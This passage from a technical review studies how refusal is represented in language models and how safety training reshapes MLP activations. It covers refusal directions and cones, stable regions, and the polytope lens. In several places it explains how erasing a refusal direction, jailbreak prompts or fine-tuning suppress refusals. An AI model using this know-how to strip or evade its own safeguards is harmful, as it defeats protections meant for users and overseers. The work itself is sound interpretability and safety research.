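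Guo and colleagues' refusal margin fits this geometry. The margin is zero where the best-scoring refusal token ties with the best-scoring compliance token, and these ties lie on flat surfaces. The boundary between refusing and complying at the first token is therefore exactly piecewise flat at the last layer, even in a model with smooth gates.

Ma and Wolfinger also label vectors at earlier layers. Their Geometric Lens takes a token's vector at some layer, runs it through the remaining layers while the token attends only to itself, and labels it with the top-scoring output token. If attention to other tokens changes this label, they describe the vector as moving to a different region. The method doesn't depend on linear regions, since one can always group vectors by the output they lead to.

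Ma and Wolfinger tested the lens on prompts that first describe a fictional world where two cities, such as Marseille and Lyon, have swapped names, and then ask for an unrelated fact, such as the location of the Louvre. Phi-2, a small language model, almost never answered Paris, but the lens gave the correct city at layer 20 in 56% of cases. On three sets of such prompts, Llama-3.1-8B was right at most 2% of the time, while the lens was right 13% to 36% of the time. Middle layers can therefore contain an answer the model does not give, which might also be true of a model that refuses. But they did not alter any vectors to test whether these labels influence the answer.

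One of the paper's theorems is wrong as stated. It gives a condition under which one token's cell lies entirely inside another's, but the proof covers only one point. In one dimension, tokens with the scores 2h and h meet the condition, yet the second token has the higher score for every negative h.

### Prompts are isolated points

Linear regions divide a continuous space, but users can only enter tokens, so each prompt is an isolated point in that space. For a fixed vocabulary and maximum length, the set of prompts is finite, as *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) points out. Llama-3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10^51 prompts of ten tokens.

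Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts produce different vectors at the last token with probability one, given random initial weights and standard training. They found no exception in billions of comparisons across six models. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the closest pairs was two code snippets that differed only in trailing line breaks, and their vectors were still 1.27 apart. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof to a model's output probabilities. It also notes that the proofs assume real numbers, whereas actual models compute with finite precision.

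Local complexity is a limited measure of robustness because typed prompts can produce only certain token vectors, with gaps between them. Fahradyan and colleagues tested language models by changing token vectors slightly, which no typed prompt can do. When a boundary runs close to a request, there may be no other possible prompt just across it.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, which, unlike prompts, can vary almost continuously. As the weights change, a boundary can move across a prompt's isolated point, or the prompt's internal vector can move across the boundary. The fact that prompts are discrete therefore weakens the partition account of adversarial inputs, but not of refusals lost through fine-tuning.

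### Refusal takes more than one forward pass

A region describes a single forward pass, which covers only one token of the answer, but refusal is a property of the whole answer. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The probability of refusal is the sum of the probabilities of all answers that count as refusals. If the software samples tokens from their probabilities, the same model can refuse a request once and comply the next time.

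The first token is an imperfect guide to whether a model will refuse. An answer that starts with "I" can continue with "can't help with that" or "can explain how". A model can also begin to refuse and then comply. If the chance of this switch were 1% at each token, the model would start to comply within 100 tokens in 63% of cases. So a small weight change could greatly reduce the refusal rate while hardly affecting the first token.

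Generation can also make the answer change suddenly, even though each pass responds smoothly to the weights. If the software always picks the top-scoring token, a tiny weight change can replace one token with another, which changes the input to every later pass. This switch happens at the border between two output cells and doesn't require any gate to flip.

### Which claims survive

| Claim about ReLU networks | Does it hold in transformers? | Conditions or reason |
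|---|---|---|
| Gate boundaries are flat in the space the layer reads | Exactly | For gates without constants behind RMSNorm |
| The decision boundary consists of flat pieces | Exactly | For the choice of the next token, at the last layer only |
| Each unit is either on or off | Approximately | Most accurate for large pre-activations |
| Small weight changes act mainly through the maps | Approximately | In MLPs; sharply focused attention heads may be an exception |
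| Each region has a single affine map | No | Smooth gates, SwiGLU, normalization and attention each prevent it |
| The whole model has a definite number of linear regions | No | Only idealized versions have one |

When the keys are fixed, attention has its own exact partition of query space into cells, because the key with the highest score in each cell is the same at every temperature.

A claim that refusal depends on linear regions is therefore most precise when it is about the gates of one MLP layer at one token position. An explanation of refusal as a behaviour must also connect those gates to the whole answer.

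## Whether refusal corresponds to regions, directions or cones

On current evidence, refusal looks more like a position along a few directions in the residual stream than membership in particular linear regions. Researchers can induce or suppress refusal in many models by moving activations along a single direction. The evidence that linear regions carry meaning comes mostly from image classes, ordinary prose and toxic text, not from refusals. Both descriptions can be true, because requests on one side of a flat boundary at one layer may fall in many linear regions at an earlier layer.

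The toy network's score, for example, is 2 h1 − h2 − 0.5, so in the space of hidden vectors (h1, h2), the refused inputs lie on one side of the straight line 2 h1 − h2 = 0.5. They fill a half-plane, or a half-space in higher dimensions, and the refusal direction is (2, −1). In the input space, the same refused inputs fill parts of two wedges, and their border bends at the diagonal.

| Candidate | What would determine refusal | Prediction |
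|---|---|---|
| Linear region | Which gates are on | Requests with the same activation pattern get the same response |
| Stable region | Which large, flat part of activation space the vector is in | Small moves have almost no effect until the vector nears a border |
| Single direction | How far the vector extends along it | Moving any vector far enough along it switches the behaviour |
| Cone of directions | How far the vector extends along any of several directions | Moving along any of them, or any mixture of them, switches the behaviour |

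The first prediction already failed in the toy network, where two inputs with the same activation pattern got different responses. A more plausible version is that groups of similar regions share a behaviour.

### The polytope lens

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) developed the region version for meaning in general. A polytope is a flat-sided shape, such as a linear region. Individual units and directions often respond to several unrelated things. For example, one unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both dog noses and metal poles. Black and colleagues hoped that small parts of activation space would each have a single meaning. They proposed a group of nearby regions as the basic unit of meaning, because neighbouring regions differ in only one gate and usually have similar affine maps.

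"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" clustered nearby activations from InceptionV1 and from the MLP layers of GPT-2 small. Most clusters seemed to have one meaning. For GPT-2, the paper also clustered activation patterns alone, meaning which gates were on, and used the number of differing gates as the distance. GPT-2's gates are smooth, so "on" here means that a unit is above its threshold. Some of the clusters based on these patterns contained decimal points, references to figures and tables, or terms for groups of patients in medical trials.

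The researchers decided what counted as one meaning by looking at the inputs in each cluster and labelling them. This leaves room for interpretation, as in the label "words followed by commas (or conjunctive pronouns?)".

Clusters are also weak evidence for regions in particular, because a network whose output changes gradually will tend to place similar inputs close together, whether or not region boundaries separate the groups. Black and colleagues split the layer 4 activations of the same model, GPT-2 small, into 64 directions and found that these also had largely consistent meanings, even across different regions.

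Their second experiment tested boundaries more directly. For each pair of images, they measured boundary density by counting the gates that differed and dividing by the distance between the activation vectors. In the trained InceptionV1, boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant, grew towards the output, and was absent in an untrained network. The equivalent prediction for refusal is that boundaries are denser between a refused and an answered request than between two refused ones. This can fail in the toy network. No gate differs between (1, 0.6), which it refuses, and (1, 0.4), which it answers, but one differs between (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1), which it also refuses.

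A third prediction held only partly. If regions determine what a direction means, making an activation vector longer or shorter should change the predicted class where boundaries are dense. Boundary density peaked about halfway between the original vector and zero, but many class changes happened far from zero, where boundaries were sparse.

Black and colleagues were unsure whether the approach was worth its complexity. They acknowledged that it would add little if networks mostly represent features as directions. They also did not know how to break a group of regions into separate features, or how to extend the approach to attention.

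### Detecting toxic text from gates

Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2024), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, studied a problem closer to harmful requests. They computed seven numbers per MLP layer for each text. Four are the average, minimum, maximum and spread, across tokens, of the share of gates that are on. The other three describe the distance from each token's vector to the nearest gate boundary. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, which gives 224 numbers per text.

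They then trained simple classifiers on these numbers to recognize toxic text. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic text above a random non-toxic one (50% for guessing).

| Test | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed dataset, all layers | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Mixed dataset, first three layers only | 94.7% | 93.7% |
| Separate test with clean Wikipedia comments among the non-toxic texts, all layers | 89.8% | 88.1% |

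The best existing toxicity classifier tested reached 82.1% on the mixed dataset. Part of the advantage of using seven numbers per layer may come from recognizing the source of a text rather than its toxicity. The same numbers could be used to distinguish mathematics, code, legal opinions and medical papers with an average score above 98%, and the toxicity-detection scores were lower in the separate test.

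Gate statistics clearly contain information about content, but this does not show where refusal is represented. The Mistral-7B model had not been trained on human feedback, yet it scored almost as high as Llama-2-7B, so the information must come largely from pretraining. A model can also contain information about harmfulness without acting on it, as Cao and colleagues found in fine-tuned models that had stopped refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, describes similar evidence from Zhao and colleagues, who found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens that follow it. Some prompts suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

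The seven numbers do not identify a region either, because two tokens can have the same share of active gates with no active gate in common. To link regions to refusal, researchers would need to record which gates are on and test whether changing them changes the answer.

### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, started from the model's output instead of its gates. They took two prompts and recorded the residual stream vectors A and B at the last token after the first layer. They then ran the first prompt again with A replaced by

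A + α(B − A),

using 50 values of α between 0 and 1. For each value, they measured how far the vector after the last layer was from its original value.

If the model responded evenly, this distance would grow in a straight line. It roughly did so for similar prompts, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". For dissimilar prompts, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. They tested OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from books. The jump was sharper in larger models and later in training, while untrained models responded almost evenly. The researchers saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama, but not in Gemma.

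In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 gates in the last layer had different signs at the two ends of the path, although the path typically crossed only one border between stable regions. This count underestimates the gate boundaries crossed, because it leaves out the other 23 layers and any gate that flipped and flipped back. A stable region therefore seems to contain a very large number of activation patterns with similar outputs. If refusal works the same way, it corresponds to a very large number of linear regions rather than to a single one.

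But the flips could still cause the jump. Janiak and colleagues compared only the two ends of the path, so the flips may be spread along it or concentrated where the output changes. Counting the flips at each of the 50 steps would show which. Even if they were concentrated there, that would not prove that they cause the jump, because sharply focused attention can also produce a steep change.

It is also unclear whether stable regions correspond to behaviours such as refusal. The experiments used ordinary prose, and the strongest contrasts may partly reflect the last token, since pairs with very gradual changes consistently ended in the same token and pairs with very sharp changes ended in different ones. A better test for refusal would compare a harmful request with a harmless one that ends in the same words, and measure the refusal margin at each step between them.

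If refused requests lie in large stable regions, small weight changes should have little effect on most refusals. A refusal would be fragile only if the request was already near its region's border, or if fine-tuning moved that border a long way.

### One direction, with an offset

The most direct evidence about refusal comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they averaged the residual stream vectors for harmful requests and for harmless requests, and subtracted one average from the other:

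r = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless).

Erasing this direction from the model's activations suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applied the same method to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, comparing refused prompts with answered ones, and found both effects.

In the toy network, the refused inputs (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1) have hidden vectors (0.6, 0.4) and (0.6, 0). The answered inputs (1, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.3) have hidden vectors (0.4, 0.6) and (0, 0.2). Subtracting the answered average from the refused average gives (0.4, −0.2), which points in the same direction as (2, −1). Other examples would give a slightly different direction.

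Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, added a correction. Erasing a direction sets a vector's component along it to zero, but zero need not mean "no refusal". If the toy network's final constant were 0.2 instead of −0.5, an input that turned both hidden units off would have no component along the refusal direction, yet the network would refuse it with a score of 0.2. Marshall and colleagues therefore measure refusal from a reference point h_0, the average vector for harmless requests:

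α(h) = r · (h − h_0) / ‖r‖².

α is 0 for an average harmless request and 1 for an average harmful one. In tests on ten models, including Llama 3 70B, setting α controlled refusal more consistently than adding the direction alone. The reference point mattered most in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network that produced nonsense after ordinary erasure but coherent text when the erasure used the reference point. Control was still imperfect, which Marshall and colleagues suggest may be because their directions are inaccurate or because this kind of editing does not erase refusal completely.

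Marshall and colleagues use a single affine function for all requests. If the relationship between activations and refusal varied greatly between linear regions, one function should work poorly. The function's success suggests that refusal depends on a similar combination of activations across many regions.

Moving a vector along the refusal direction, as these interventions do, can also flip many gates. If key vectors are randomly oriented and there are no constants, adding a vector half as long as the original and at right angles to it would flip about 15% of the gates, or roughly 2,100 in a layer with 14,336 units. A successful intervention therefore shows that the direction can control refusal, but not that the rest of the model works linearly, because later layers could respond mainly through their linear maps or through gate flips.

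### Cones and multiple kinds of refusal

A model can have more than one refusal direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for directions with two properties. Adding more of the direction should make refusal steadily more likely, and erasing it should remove refusals while leaving answers to harmless requests unchanged. They then looked for sets of directions b_1, …, b_N at right angles to each other such that every mixture

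r = λ_1 b_1 + … + λ_N b_N, with all λ_i ≥ 0,

also had these properties. Such mixtures form a cone.

They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. They tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and erasing each one. As the number of dimensions increased, more of these directions had only a weak effect on refusal. Larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones, possibly because their residual streams are wider (5,120 dimensions in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model).

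A refusal cone differs from a linear region because it contains directions in which a vector can move, whereas a region contains the vectors themselves. Linear regions are also cones when the network's gates have no constants, but this similarity is a coincidence. The gates define the regions, while Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones by optimizing for an effect on the model's answers.

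A single flat border could still separate refusal from compliance even if refusal directions form a cone, because many directions besides the border's perpendicular, w, lead across it. If w lies in the middle of an N-dimensional cone, a step along any one of the cone's orthogonal basis vectors b_i moves a vector 1/√N times as far towards the border as an equal step along w, or about 45% as far in five dimensions. The weaker effects in larger cones are therefore compatible with a flat border.

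Wollschläger and colleagues argue that refusal involves several separate mechanisms. Directions at right angles to each other can still interact because later layers mix them, and erasing one direction often weakened another in later layers. The researchers therefore also searched for directions that did not affect each other in this way. They found several in each model, each with less effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing more of them together removed more refusals. This suggests that refusal has several partly independent inputs, but these could still add up to one score. The search also used the same target answers for every direction, which may have made it harder to find distinct mechanisms.

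More recent evidence supports the idea that refusal is one decision with several inputs. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 11 sets of requests that models decline, including hate speech, professional advice, incomplete questions and harmless requests that sound dangerous. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

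Despite these differences, adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. As the intervention became stronger, the model refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing information. We would expect this if the different directions led across the same border.

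Erasing the direction for safety refusals stopped models from refusing most harmful requests, but they still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Erasing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets reduced every kind of refusal. One direction can therefore be enough to control refusal without containing everything that contributes to it.

### The safety polytope

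Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, used several flat borders instead of one. They define the safe set as all feature vectors f that satisfy

φ_k · f ≤ ξ_k for every k.

Each condition is one side, or facet, of a polytope, and a text that violates any condition counts as unsafe. Chen and colleagues learned the facets from examples labelled safe or unsafe, using activations from Llama-2-7B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2-1.5B. Some facets specialized in a particular kind of harm, such as kidnapping or bullying, although the labels did not distinguish between kinds of harm.

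Although this polytope has flat sides like the network's linear regions, it is not one of them. Its facets are learned in a separate training process, not defined by the model's gates. The features f are also not residual stream vectors, because Chen and colleagues first pass the activations through an additional trained ReLU layer.

With Ministral-8B, increasing the number of facets from one to 40 raised accuracy at classifying texts as safe or unsafe from 76.8% to 82.5%. Across the three models, the benefits levelled off at about 20 to 30 facets, and many facets were rarely active. An ordinary neural network with a similar number of parameters was slightly better at recognizing attacks, so the results do not show that a polytope is the natural shape of safe text. The labels also describe whether text is safe, not whether the model would refuse.

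### A flat border across many regions

For a given model, layer and token position, the best simple description of refusal is a half-space, meaning that the model tends to refuse when α(h) is above some threshold. This is an approximation, because different kinds of refusal have partly different directions and a single direction does not give perfect control. A small number of directions that feed into a shared decision would fit the evidence better than one direction or a list of linear regions.

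A union of many linear regions could describe the same set of requests, but only because regions are so small and numerous that some combination of them can approximate nearly any shape, including a half-space. Describing refusal as a union of regions is informative only if a limited set of gates distinguishes refused requests from answered ones.

Gates can still matter for refusal by determining where a request falls along the refusal direction. Because the residual stream is a sum, each MLP unit with activation a_i and value vector v_i contributes

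a_i (r · v_i)

to the stream's component along r. Thousands of units can therefore affect refusal a little without any particular activation pattern being necessary.

The 2026 experiments by Joad and colleagues compare directions with each other, not with activation patterns. To compare the two accounts, researchers could select requests with nearly the same α and test whether their gates still predict which ones the model refuses. The prediction would have to work on new requests, because a classifier given thousands of gates can easily find a chance pattern in a small sample. If the gates did not improve the prediction, this would favour the half-space account. If a few gates consistently improved it, and switching them changed the model's answers, regions would affect refusal in a way that the direction does not capture.

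## What safety training changes in the MLP layers

Safety training seems to work mainly by slightly shifting the activations of very many MLP units, and much less by switching units on or off. In principle, it could create new region boundaries in a layer by changing the key vectors, move activations across existing boundaries, or leave the gates as they are and change how much each unit contributes. The difference matters for fragility because if training moves an activation just across an existing boundary, a small weight change could move it back.

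### A small shift away from toxic units

Lee and colleagues gave the most direct account of safety training in terms of activation regions, though they studied toxic language in GPT-2 medium rather than refusal. They trained a linear classifier that recognized toxic comments from the last layer's residual stream with 94% accuracy. The classifier's weights define a toxicity direction. They picked out the 128 MLP units whose value vectors align most closely with this direction, here called toxic units. Many of these vectors make swear words or insults more likely. Subtracting just one of them from the last layer's residual stream lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

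Next they applied DPO, using pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, and the score fell to 0.208. Yet every parameter, including the keys and values of the toxic units, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The model still had its toxic units but activated them less. Lee and colleagues trace this to changes further upstream:

1. A toxic unit activates when the residual stream x is on the positive side of its boundary, where k·x > 0. They call this half-space the unit's activation region.
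2. Training slightly changes the value vectors of units in earlier layers.
3. Most of those units are inactive on any given token. GPT-2 uses GELU, so an inactive unit outputs a small negative number instead of zero, and its value vector still enters the stream with its sign reversed.
4. Most of the changes in these value vectors point away from the direction in which the stream ends up moving. The negative outputs reverse them, so they push the stream the right way.
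5. When the stream reaches the toxic unit, it has moved by a fairly consistent offset δ. The unit's pre-activation is now k·x + k·δ, and k·δ is negative.

Tiny changes can add up to a large offset because there are so many of them. More than 70,000 units come before layer 19, which contains one of the most toxic units. Suppose 70,000 units each output −0.1 and their value vectors each move by 0.001 directly against δ. The stream then moves by 7 along δ. If the same changes pointed in random directions, they would add up to only about 0.03.

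The offset can push a toxic unit across its boundary or lower its output while leaving it in the same region. If the pre-activation is 0.5 and k·δ is −0.7, the unit crosses the boundary and its output falls from 0.35 to −0.08. If k·δ is only −0.3, the unit stays in its region, but its output still falls by two thirds, to 0.12. Lee and colleagues describe the change as a crossing, in which the stream bypasses the toxic regions, but their main measurement, a drop in average activation, is consistent with both effects.

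The mathematics of preference training gives a reason to expect a consistent offset. For one preferred and one rejected next token, the difference in log-probability is the dot product of the last layer's vector and a direction that is the same for every prompt. *MetaSteer* (2026) therefore approximates the effect of DPO as adding a fixed vector to that layer. The approximation is local and covers a single pair of tokens, but real training data contain many pairs, whose directions may differ.

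### Larger regions or stronger activation

Lee and colleagues also found that rescaling a few weights in the trained model restored its toxicity. They explain that this enlarged the toxic regions, so the stream passed through them again. But by their own definition, multiplying a key vector by a positive number doesn't change the region, because k·x keeps its sign. It only makes the unit respond more strongly inside the region. At a pre-activation of 0.5, doubling the key raises the GELU output from 0.35 to 0.84, while at −0.5 the output only changes from −0.154 to −0.159 and the unit stays inactive.

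The units in GPT-2 also have constants, which the definition omits. If a unit's key k grows by a factor a while its constant c stays the same, the boundary moves from k·x = −c to k·x = −c/a. When c is negative, this enlarges the region, though never beyond k·x = 0.

The result is evidence that preference training does not make the residual stream bypass every toxic region. Stronger activation can restore toxicity only if the residual stream still enters some of these regions after training, so some tokens must remain inside them, with lower activations than before.

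### Graded shifts across all units

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of the drop in toxicity from preference training comes from lower activations in toxic units. They took four models before this training and set the activations of the 256 most toxic units to the averages measured after it. This reproduced 24% of the drop in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B, which suggests that these lower activations don't explain most of it.

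The rest came from small shifts across all MLP units. Value vectors again barely changed, but the average activation shift ranged from 0.7% in Llama to 17% in Mistral. Between 52% and 58% of units contributed less to the toxicity direction, while the others contributed more, for a net reduction. Yang and colleagues sort the units that contributed less into four groups. An anti-toxic value vector points away from the toxicity direction.

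| Value vector | Activation before training | Change during training | Share of these units, GPT-2 medium | Share of these units, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Positive | Falls | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Toxic | Negative | Falls further | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Anti-toxic | Positive | Rises further | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Anti-toxic | Negative | Rises | 50.9% | 25.5% |

The third column follows from how the groups are defined. When a value vector stays fixed, a toxic unit can add less toxicity only if its activation falls, and an anti-toxic unit can reduce toxicity more only if its activation rises. Across all units, though, the activation shifts had almost no correlation with how toxic a unit's value vector was. Intervening on the units provides stronger evidence. The last column of the next table comes from a separate experiment in which the researchers changed 55% of the units by 1% each,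 lowering toxic contributions and raising anti-toxic ones.

| Model | Toxicity before training | After DPO | 256 toxic units set to trained values | All four groups set to trained values | 1% edits, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.203 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.216 |
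| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.125 |

Setting all four groups to their trained values came close to the effect of DPO in two models and exceeded it in the other two. It can exceed DPO because the selection leaves out the units that training pushed the wrong way. (The scores for GPT-2 medium differ from those of Lee and colleagues because the two teams used different toxicity classifiers.)

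The 1% edits give the most informative result for an account based on gate flips. Multiplying an activation by 0.99 or 1.01 cannot change its sign, so none of these edits flips a gate directly, though the altered residual stream could still flip some gates in later layers. Reducing toxicity as much as DPO does therefore doesn't require switching toxic units off. The edits did make the text slightly worse on one measure of quality.

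Most of the 100 most toxic units in GPT-2 medium were also inactive on average to begin with, with a weakly negative average activation both before and after training. A unit with a negative average can still be active on some tokens, so some units probably did switch from active to inactive there, but switching off cannot describe what happened to the typical toxic unit.

The three larger models have gated MLPs like SwiGLU, which multiply the gate's output by a second factor. Yang and colleagues attribute the negative activations, about half of the total, to smooth activation functions, but a negative second factor can also produce them, even when the gate is wide open. The sign of an activation therefore doesn't show whether the gate is open, and a unit in one of the negative groups may be strongly active.

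Counting gate flips during safety training would settle the question, but the closest available measurement comes from fine-tuning on specialist subjects. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) compared the activation patterns of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 models before and after such fine-tuning and found only slight differences in every model family.

### A weight change that acts on unsafe inputs

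Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* that safety training shifts inputs selectively. Shifting them all by the same amount would also disturb harmless requests. They built an artificial language that imitates requests such as "design a bicycle" and "design a bomb", where safety depends on the combination of task and object. Strings generated by a grammar stood in for objects, and rules for substituting one symbol for another stood in for tasks. The model learned to apply the rules to safe combinations and to output a special "null" symbol, representing refusal, for unsafe ones.

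The model was a small transformer with six blocks and about three million parameters. The researchers trained it for safety in three ways: supervised examples, DPO and unlearning, which also penalizes the unsafe answers. All three versions handled at least 98% of both safe and unsafe inputs correctly.

They then examined the weight change ΔW in the matrix that produces the pre-activations of an MLP layer, whose rows are the key vectors. Any such change is a sum of simple parts,

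ΔW x = Σ σ_i (v_i · x) u_i,

where v_i is an input direction, u_i the output direction it triggers and σ_i the strength. In the last two blocks, a few parts dominated. Unsafe inputs had large components along the leading v_i, while safe inputs had almost none, so ΔW changed the processing of unsafe inputs and left safe ones nearly alone.

The output directions u_i lay mostly in the left null space of the original weights W, meaning they were nearly at right angles to everything W could produce (W^T u_i ≈ 0). Unsafe inputs therefore had combinations of pre-activations that the original layer could not have produced. Safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters in the layers' activations, and the unsafe cluster stretched along a single direction.

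Part of this alignment comes from the layer's dimensions. The layer maps 192 numbers to 768, so W can reach at most a quarter of the dimensions of its output space. A random vector of length 1 would already have a component of about 0.87 in the null space. The more informative result is that the alignment was clearly weaker in ordinary instruction training.

ΔW changes the key vectors, which moves the boundaries of the linear regions. If ΔW has a single part, unit i's key changes by σ u_i v, where u_i here is the unit's entry in the output direction, so every boundary tilts towards or away from the same direction v. Suppose a unit has a pre-activation of 0.4 before the change and σ u_i is −0.1. A safe input with v·x = 0 leaves the pre-activation unchanged. An unsafe input with v·x = 3 lowers it to 0.1, and one with v·x = 5 lowers it to −0.1 and flips the gate. The same change produces both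 graded shifts and gate flips, and Jain and colleagues did not measure them separately.

They also varied the amount of safety training after the fact by using the weights W + αΔW. Raising α from 0 to 1 steadily separated the two clusters and changed behaviour mainly on unsafe inputs. Raising it above 1 made the model trained on supervised examples more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to evade refusal, with little loss of performance on safe inputs. Models trained with the other two methods did not benefit in this way. The gradual change is evidence against a single decisive gate, but thousands of gates flipping at different values of α would also produce it.

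The checks on real models support the selectivity result more strongly than the null-space result. Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B also separated safe from unsafe requests more clearly in their chat versions, and in Llama-2 the activations for unsafe requests changed direction more. But Meta never released a version of Llama-2 with instruction training alone, so ΔW combines the effects of instruction training and safety training. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) found a comparable selectivity in Gemma-2-9B, where instruction training changed late-layer activations on instructions but hardly changed them on ordinary web text. ΔW also lay largely in the null space, but a random change to a matrix of the same shape would have a component of about 0.79 there.

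This selectivity makes it harder to explain why refusal is so fragile. One step of plain gradient descent on an input x changes the weight matrix by a vector times x^T. If harmless inputs have no component along v, training on them cannot change how this layer responds to v. Benign fine-tuning would have to weaken refusal some other way, for example by changing earlier layers so that harmful requests no longer reach this one with a large component along v. Jain and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks also lack a large component along v, as ΔW hardly affected them.

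### Units that gain a refusal function

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) looked for the parts of language models that carry refusal by copying weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. The test requests were ones that the trained model refused and the other answered. In one pair of models, copying all MLP weights produced refusals for 27 of 30 requests from a standard test set, while copying all attention weights produced 10. Across two pairs of models and three test sets, MLP weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as attention weights. Layers 8 to 11 had the largest effect on their own, but the effects of layers did not simply add up, and copying more layers sometimes reduced refusals.

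In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) found that the units that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests are concentrated in the last tenth of the layers. Base models, which have had only pretraining, contain such units too. Intervening on these units greatly reduced refusals in chat models but mostly changed the topic or wording in base models. They conclude that later training gives an existing structure a new function.

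The two locations are compatible because copying weights shows where training made changes that matter, while comparing activations shows where their effects are most visible. A shift that begins in layers 8 to 11 could reach late units through the residual stream, much as Lee and colleagues describe.

The function may not be entirely new. Most base models refused so few requests that the intervention had little to remove, but in the largest Qwen base model it reduced refusals from 35% of requests to 21%. The existing structure also lies more in the layers than in particular units, since only 8.5% to 14% of the individual units were the same in the base and chat versions.

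*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports clearer signs of refusal before safety training. Its base models already refused 16% to 48% of harmful requests in one test set. In each model, removing a small group of MLP units, with under 1% of the parameters, eliminated these refusals. Switching off all the other MLP units instead made the model refuse every harmful request, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because a model that refuses everything would get the same score.

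No particular set of units seems to be necessary for refusal. When Yu and colleagues repeated their search on the same model, the groups of units they found overlapped by only 26%. During safety training, the overlap between one checkpoint's group and the next fell from 98% to 78%. They interpret this as gradual drift, but each search started from the previous group. Some of the drift may come from the search, because many groups work equally well.

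They also restricted safety training to the units they had found. With supervised examples, this reduced Llama-3-8B's attack success rate from 50% to about 5%. Training equally many random units reduced it to 20%, so training can build refusal into many different parts of the MLP layers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a fixed set of gates marks a request as harmful.

*Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) examined seven units that influence safety behaviour, before and after training. The units kept writing in the same direction, but the gap between their activations on harmful and harmless prompts grew by a factor of up to a thousand. The paper presents this as an interpretation of how refusal arises, not an established mechanism.

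### Boundaries, activations or maps

The evidence best fits a variant of the second possibility, in which safety training moves activations but mostly within the regions they already occupy. Movement within a region belongs to the map term rather than the gate term, even though training barely changes the value vectors.

The evidence that safety training creates new boundaries is weakest in the models trained with DPO. Most key vectors in GPT-2 medium turned by far less than 8 degrees, which is roughly the angle for a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original vector. Boundaries did tilt in the artificial-language model, selectively for unsafe inputs, and they may also tilt in chat models after heavier training. In the input space of a whole network, boundaries also move whenever earlier layers change, but this follows from the shift in activations and is not a separate mechanism.

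*Representational Inertia* (2026) gives another reason to look at earlier layers. It reports that a fine-tuned model reverts to the base model's behaviour when it receives the base model's activations at a particular layer. The layers after that point must therefore still process those activations much as they did before fine-tuning, which would be surprising if training had extensively redrawn their linear regions.

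Zong and colleagues copied all three matrices of each MLP together. Copying them separately could further distinguish the possibilities. Copying only a layer's gate matrix would move its gate boundaries without changing its value vectors, while copying only the value vectors would change what its units add to the residual stream without moving any boundary in that layer. If the gate matrices alone transferred most refusals, and a count on individual tokens showed that many gates had flipped, that would be the first direct evidence from safety training for the partition account.

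## Which small weight changes break refusal, and what changes inside the model

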